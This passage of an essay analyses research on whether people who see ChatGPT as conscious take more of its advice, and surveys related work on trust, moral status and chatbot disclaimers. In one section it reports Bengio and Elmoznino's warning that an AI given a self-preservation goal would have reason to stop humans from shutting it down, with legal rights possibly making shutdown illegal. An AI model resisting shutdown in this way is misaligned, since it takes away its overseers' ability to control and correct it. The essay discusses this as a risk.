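- In the experiment reported in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026), researchers varied a chatbot's warmth, competence and empathy on topics that included relationships. They asked about trust and perceived empathy, but not about whether the chatbot could feel.
- Banks and Li (2026), in *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, did measure attributed experience before people chatted with a Replika companion. People who already thought AI could feel expected to be more in sync with the companion, while those who credited AI with more agency expected to find the relationship more inspiring and fulfilling. The outcome was how suitable the AI seemed as a companion, and no one had to decide whether to take its advice.
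- Liew, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors*, surveyed 758 people about LLMs as moral advisers. Those who thought LLMs more intelligent also thought them more capable of moral judgment. The researchers left perceived experience out of their model on the grounds that people attribute very little of it to LLMs.

In *A moral Turing test*, people agreed more with moral justifications that they believed a human had written, regardless of who had actually written them. This may be because people prefer moral advice from something that can feel, but humans differ from LLMs in many other ways that could explain the result.

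None of these studies directly tests Colombatto and colleagues' suggestion. A direct test would have to measure or change how much people believe an LLM can feel, then record whether they follow its personal, moral or emotional advice.

### Stakes, advice quality and the people studied

Participants in the 2025 study lost nothing by getting a population wrong, and they could not look up the answer within the task. Someone asking an LLM about a drug dose can check the answer elsewhere. Cohn and colleagues found that adults aged 58 to 78 were more likely to verify an LLM's information about medication and health disorders, while those aged 18 to 26 were more likely to verify its information about cooking. A person might therefore think an LLM is very intelligent and still wait for a pharmacist to confirm its answer before acting on it.

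Participants in the 2025 study also had almost no way to judge the mediocre advice they received. When people can judge advice, its quality may matter far more than their beliefs about the AI's mind. In Chen and colleagues' study, a self-contradictory explanation reduced agreement from 85% to 62%, while a one-point difference on the cognitive scale was associated with a difference in agreement of about 3 percentage points. Perceived intelligence may have the most influence when people have little else to base their decision on.

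Chen and colleagues, like the 2025 team, recruited US adults through Prolific, but they excluded people who used LLMs more than twice a week or had a background in computer science. The link between attributed intelligence and advice-taking has therefore appeared in a broad sample and among lighter users, all of them in the US. The studies by Jang and colleagues and by Mizrak and colleagues included people outside the US, but neither measured attributed intelligence and experience alongside advice-taking.

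Beliefs about LLMs are also changing. In Chen and colleagues' two samples, the average cognitive rating fell from 5.58 in November 2024 to 5.22 in August 2025. The 2024 averages may already be out of date, although the link between perceived intelligence and advice-taking could persist.

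## What does the finding mean for the debate over AI consciousness?

The debate mixes three questions: whether an LLM is conscious, whether people believe it is, and what follows if they do. Experts disagree about the first. In *The illusion of AI consciousness* (The Transmitter, 2026), the neuroscientists Hadid, Jerbi and Krakauer find no evidence that current systems experience anything. They use blindsight to show that skilled behaviour need not involve experience. People with blindsight, which follows damage to the visual cortex, report seeing nothing in part of their visual field, yet they guess better than chance where objects are. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues in *AI and Consciousness* (2026) that we don't know whether AI systems are conscious, and that we still won't know when companies have built thousands or millions of systems whose consciousness is in dispute.

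Researchers can study what people believe about AI consciousness, and what they do as a result, without settling the debate over whether AI is conscious. Colombatto and colleagues looked at one possible effect of such beliefs, whether people accept factual advice. Someone who sees ChatGPT as conscious might also confide in it, mourn when OpenAI retires a model, or campaign for its rights, but the study did not cover these behaviors.

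### Who worries about over-trust?

Colombatto and colleagues refer to "common concerns" about how attributing consciousness to AI affects trust. In *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, Shevlin (2026) describes one version, in which LLMs mislead people into seeing mental states that aren't there, and people may then wrongly trust them, empathise with them or invest in the relationship. One reason to expect this, according to the philosopher Uwe Peters (2026) in *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*, is that people who genuinely believe a chatbot is conscious may be overestimating its capacities, which raises the risk that they trust it too much.

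The 2025 result weakens this argument as it applies to factual advice, because people who rated ChatGPT as more conscious did not take more of its advice. But they reported more general trust in it, so the argument may still hold for attitudes.

The best-known warnings about AI that seems conscious are mostly about risks other than people taking its advice. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, expects companies or hobbyists to build "seemingly conscious AI", which would convincingly imitate consciousness without having it. In *We must build AI for people; not to be a person* (2025), he fears that users will become dependent on such systems, lose touch with reality or demand legal rights for them. He mentions users' trust in an AI's knowledge only once, and attributes it to reliable memory, which makes the AI seem to work well. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming included memory among their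 intelligence items, so this remark fits their finding that perceived intelligence is associated with taking advice.

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his student Eric Elmoznino worry that people could lose control of AI systems that seem conscious. Their article in *Science*, which the commentary *On Bengio and Elmoznino's "Illusions of AI consciousness"* quotes at length, begins with the possibility that people will give such systems a goal of self-preservation. A sufficiently intelligent system with that goal would have reason to stop humans from turning it off. If the law also gave it a right to survive, shutting it down could be illegal even when safety required it. Bengio and Elmoznino compare this with nuclear disarmament, which is difficult even though nobody thinks the bombs have a right to exist. MediaPost reports that the neuroscientist Anil Seth has similarly warned that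 we would lose our ability to control AI if we granted it rights.

The finding about advice-taking doesn't affect these arguments, because a voter could ignore ChatGPT's advice about the population of Colombia and still support a law against deleting it.

### Opposite links within one rating

Colombatto and colleagues' idea that opposite links cancel out within the consciousness rating depends on how closely that rating follows each dimension. Their regression gives:

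consciousness = constant + 1.48 × experience + 0.16 × intelligence − 0.01 × (intelligence × experience)

As in the regression for switching, the coefficients 1.48 and 0.16 apply to people who rate the other dimension at zero. The paper rounds the last coefficient, but its other statistics imply a value of about −0.006. For someone with average ratings, then, rating experience 10 points higher goes with rating consciousness about 11 points higher, while rating intelligence 10 points higher goes with an increase of about 1 point.

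People who saw more feeling in ChatGPT also tended to see more intelligence in it, with a correlation of about 0.4, calculated from the paper's comparison of the two averages. Someone who rated ChatGPT as highly conscious was therefore likely to give it above-average ratings for both, but especially for feeling.

The switching slopes calculated earlier (about −4.5 percentage points for every 10 points of experience, and +4.3 for every 10 of intelligence) show how far the two could cancel. For someone who rates ChatGPT 10 points above average on both, the expected difference is close to zero. For someone 10 points above average on experience but only 5 on intelligence, it is:

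−4.5 + 2.2 = −2.3 percentage points

Consciousness ratings follow experience more closely than intelligence, so incomplete cancelling of this kind is plausible. It would leave the small negative link that the study found.

If that explanation is right, the result depends on why people see consciousness in an LLM. They might take more of its advice if its reasoning impressed them, but less if its talk of sadness moved them. If most people were impressed by the reasoning, higher consciousness ratings could go with more advice-taking. The paper does not report a model that includes ratings of consciousness, intelligence and capacity for feeling together, so it is also unclear whether seeing consciousness is related to advice-taking among people who agree on the other two.

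### What does a rating of 6 or 20 express?

Philosophers, like journalists, disagree about how to read low ratings on the consciousness scale. Shevlin treats the answers in the 2024 survey as probabilities, so a person who chose 20 thought ChatGPT was probably not conscious. Peters writes that the majority claimed it was conscious, which counts that same person among those who called it conscious.

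Peters also argues that even a plain statement such as "ChatGPT is conscious" can express any of ten attitudes, from strategic pretence to bizarre delusion. Some involve only a readiness to say the words, while others involve reasoning and acting as if the words were true. The table applies four of these attitudes to the study and adds simple uncertainty.

| What the rating expresses | Example | What the study would then show |
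|---|---|---|
| Conformity | Someone gives the answer that seems expected | Very little about belief, because the person may not hold one |
| Imagination | Someone plays along, as with a character in a film | Very little, unless the game carries over into a geography quiz |
| Acceptance | Someone treats ChatGPT as conscious in case it can suffer | Caution about an AI's welfare does not go with more deference on facts |
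| Uncertainty | Someone thinks there is a 20% chance | Being open to the idea does not go with more deference, though firm belief might |
| Belief | Someone sincerely thinks ChatGPT has experiences | Believers do not defer more on facts |

Conformity could help explain why consciousness ratings were correlated with reported trust but not with switching answers. Peters suggests that survey respondents may see consciousness as a good thing and, when unsure, credit AI with it because that seems the agreeable answer. The same people might give an agreeable answer about trust, but keep their own answer to a factual question, such as whether Colombia has more people than Germany, when they think it is right.

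A real link between believing ChatGPT is conscious and taking its advice could also be hidden, because some people who give high ratings may not hold that belief. If one in five of them did, and these believers switched 10 percentage points more often than everyone else, the group with high ratings would switch only 2 points more on average. The study is good evidence against a sizeable positive link between the ratings and advice-taking, but weaker evidence about committed believers, because it had no way to identify them.

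Shevlin distinguishes "ironic" attributions, like those we make to characters in a novel, from "unironic" ones that people would sincerely stand by. Looking at what people do can help tell the two apart. The Google engineer Blake Lemoine, who sought legal representation for the company's LLM LaMDA in 2022, made an unironic attribution. Few people would take such a risk if they were only pretending. Colombatto and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on a single self-report question, and suggest that behavioural measures might reveal more.

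Shevlin cites a 2025 survey in which the Collective Intelligence Project asked people about belief directly. About a third of more than 3,000 people across seventy countries said they had at some point believed their chatbot was sentient or conscious. That share is far lower than the 57% and 67% of Americans who rated ChatGPT above the bottom of the scale, but the samples and questions differ too much for a close comparison.

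### Moral concern without deference

Seeing an AI as conscious could change how people treat it even if it doesn't make them rely more on its advice. In *The perceived role of consciousness in moral status attributions*, Hirschhorn, Negro and Mudrik (2026) tested how closely people connect consciousness with moral status, which is mattering morally for one's own sake. They used direct questions, moral dilemmas and judgments about a range of entities. The main survey had 1,143 respondents and a preregistered follow-up had 350, some paid and some volunteers, according to *Minds Matter*, High Level Cognition Lab's online guide to the data.

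Respondents strongly associated consciousness with moral status, but they granted moral status to some entities without attributing consciousness to them, and denied it to others that they considered conscious. Their judgments fell into distinct patterns, which their personal backgrounds helped predict. If more people come to see LLMs as conscious, moral concern for LLMs will probably grow too, but people who agree on whether LLMs are conscious may still disagree on whether they deserve moral concern.

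Much may depend on what sort of consciousness people have in mind. Peters distinguishes consciousness from sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. Seeing a white wall is a conscious experience, but it need not be pleasant or unpleasant. Philosophers commonly regard sentience as enough for moral status, and people often confuse it with consciousness. In the 2007 survey of 13 characters, respondents found it more painful to harm characters they saw as having more experience. However, *The Relation Between Attributions of Mental Capacities and Moral Standing*, a study of six cultures, calls the evidence mixed on whether perceived sentience is the main source of moral standing.

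If believing that an AI has feelings does increase moral concern for it, people who think ChatGPT can suffer may care more about how it is treated while taking slightly less of its advice. A low rate of advice-taking would therefore not show that they were indifferent to its treatment.

Whether that concern would be misplaced depends on whether the system is conscious. Suleyman (2025) argues in *Seemingly conscious AI is coming* that extending moral consideration to AI because it might be conscious is premature and dangerous. The commentary on Bengio and Elmoznino argues that being certain AI is not conscious is also risky, because people might then mistreat systems that have interests. It adds that AI systems could acquire dangerous goals of self-preservation for many reasons besides appearing conscious, so removing that appearance would do little to reduce the danger.

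### Talk of feelings and talk of competence

Suleyman wants AI companies to stop encouraging the idea that their systems are conscious. He also proposes designing the systems to break that illusion at times and remind users of their limits, perhaps as a legal requirement. Bengio and Elmoznino recommend systems that look and work more like tools. Such measures might reduce attachment or premature demands for rights, but nothing in the 2025 study suggests that discouraging talk of AI feelings would make people more careful about the facts an AI gives them.

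Disclaimers that a chatbot has no feelings could even make people more likely to switch to its advice. The average experience rating was about 12 on a scale that starts at 1. If the link between these ratings and switching is causal, and disclaimers persuaded everyone to give the lowest rating, the slopes calculated earlier imply that switching would rise by about 5 to 7 percentage points. If people distrust emotional AI because they expect it to be volatile, a chatbot that keeps denying it has feelings may seem more objective. But people who watched the machine video in Chen and colleagues' experiment agreed with fewer self-contradictory answers. A reminder that a chatbot is a machine may encourage scrutiny for reasons unrelated to feelings.

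Correcting users can also harm them. Peters borrows the philosopher Lisa Bortolotti's idea of an "epistemically innocent" belief, an irrational belief that helps someone learn or think in a way that no more rational belief available to them could. A bereaved person who feels understood by a chatbot may keep telling it their life story, which could help them hold on to their memories and sense of identity. Peters does not extend this excuse to a developer who knows how the system works but finds it profitable to believe it is conscious. He also accepts that delusions about chatbots may do far more harm than good. Even so, a disclaimer could take away something that some users depend on, while only irritating others.

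For factual advice, overstating an AI's competence looks like the more immediate risk. The evidence linked advice-taking more firmly to perceived intelligence than to perceived consciousness, and Chen and colleagues found a similar link with intelligence. Some features that Suleyman thinks would make an AI seem conscious, such as fluent language, memory and planning, also correspond to items on the study's intelligence scale. He considers memory and planning a large part of what makes AI useful, so companies are unlikely to remove them. Even if a system stopped claiming to have feelings, it could still seem intelligent enough that people accept its mistakes.

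Marketing can suggest that an AI is both competent and capable of feeling. Peters notes that Replika's owners advertise their companion chatbot as "emotionally intelligent" and caring, but state on a help page that it is not sentient. The disclaimer corrects the suggestion of feeling, but does not help users judge whether the chatbot's advice is good.

More modest descriptions would reduce over-reliance only if they made the AI seem less intelligent, if this made people accept less of its advice, and if the advice they then rejected was mostly wrong. The 2025 study found a correlation between perceived intelligence and accepting advice, but it offers no evidence on the other two conditions. Chen and colleagues' companion video raised perceived intelligence, but by too little to show whether reliance would also rise.

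It is especially uncertain whether modest descriptions would lead people to reject bad advice rather than good. In Mizrak and colleagues' study, warmer messages made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, and modest descriptions might make them less likely to accept either. If so, users of an accurate system would get more answers wrong. People could better decide when to follow a system if they were told how often it is right about a particular kind of question.
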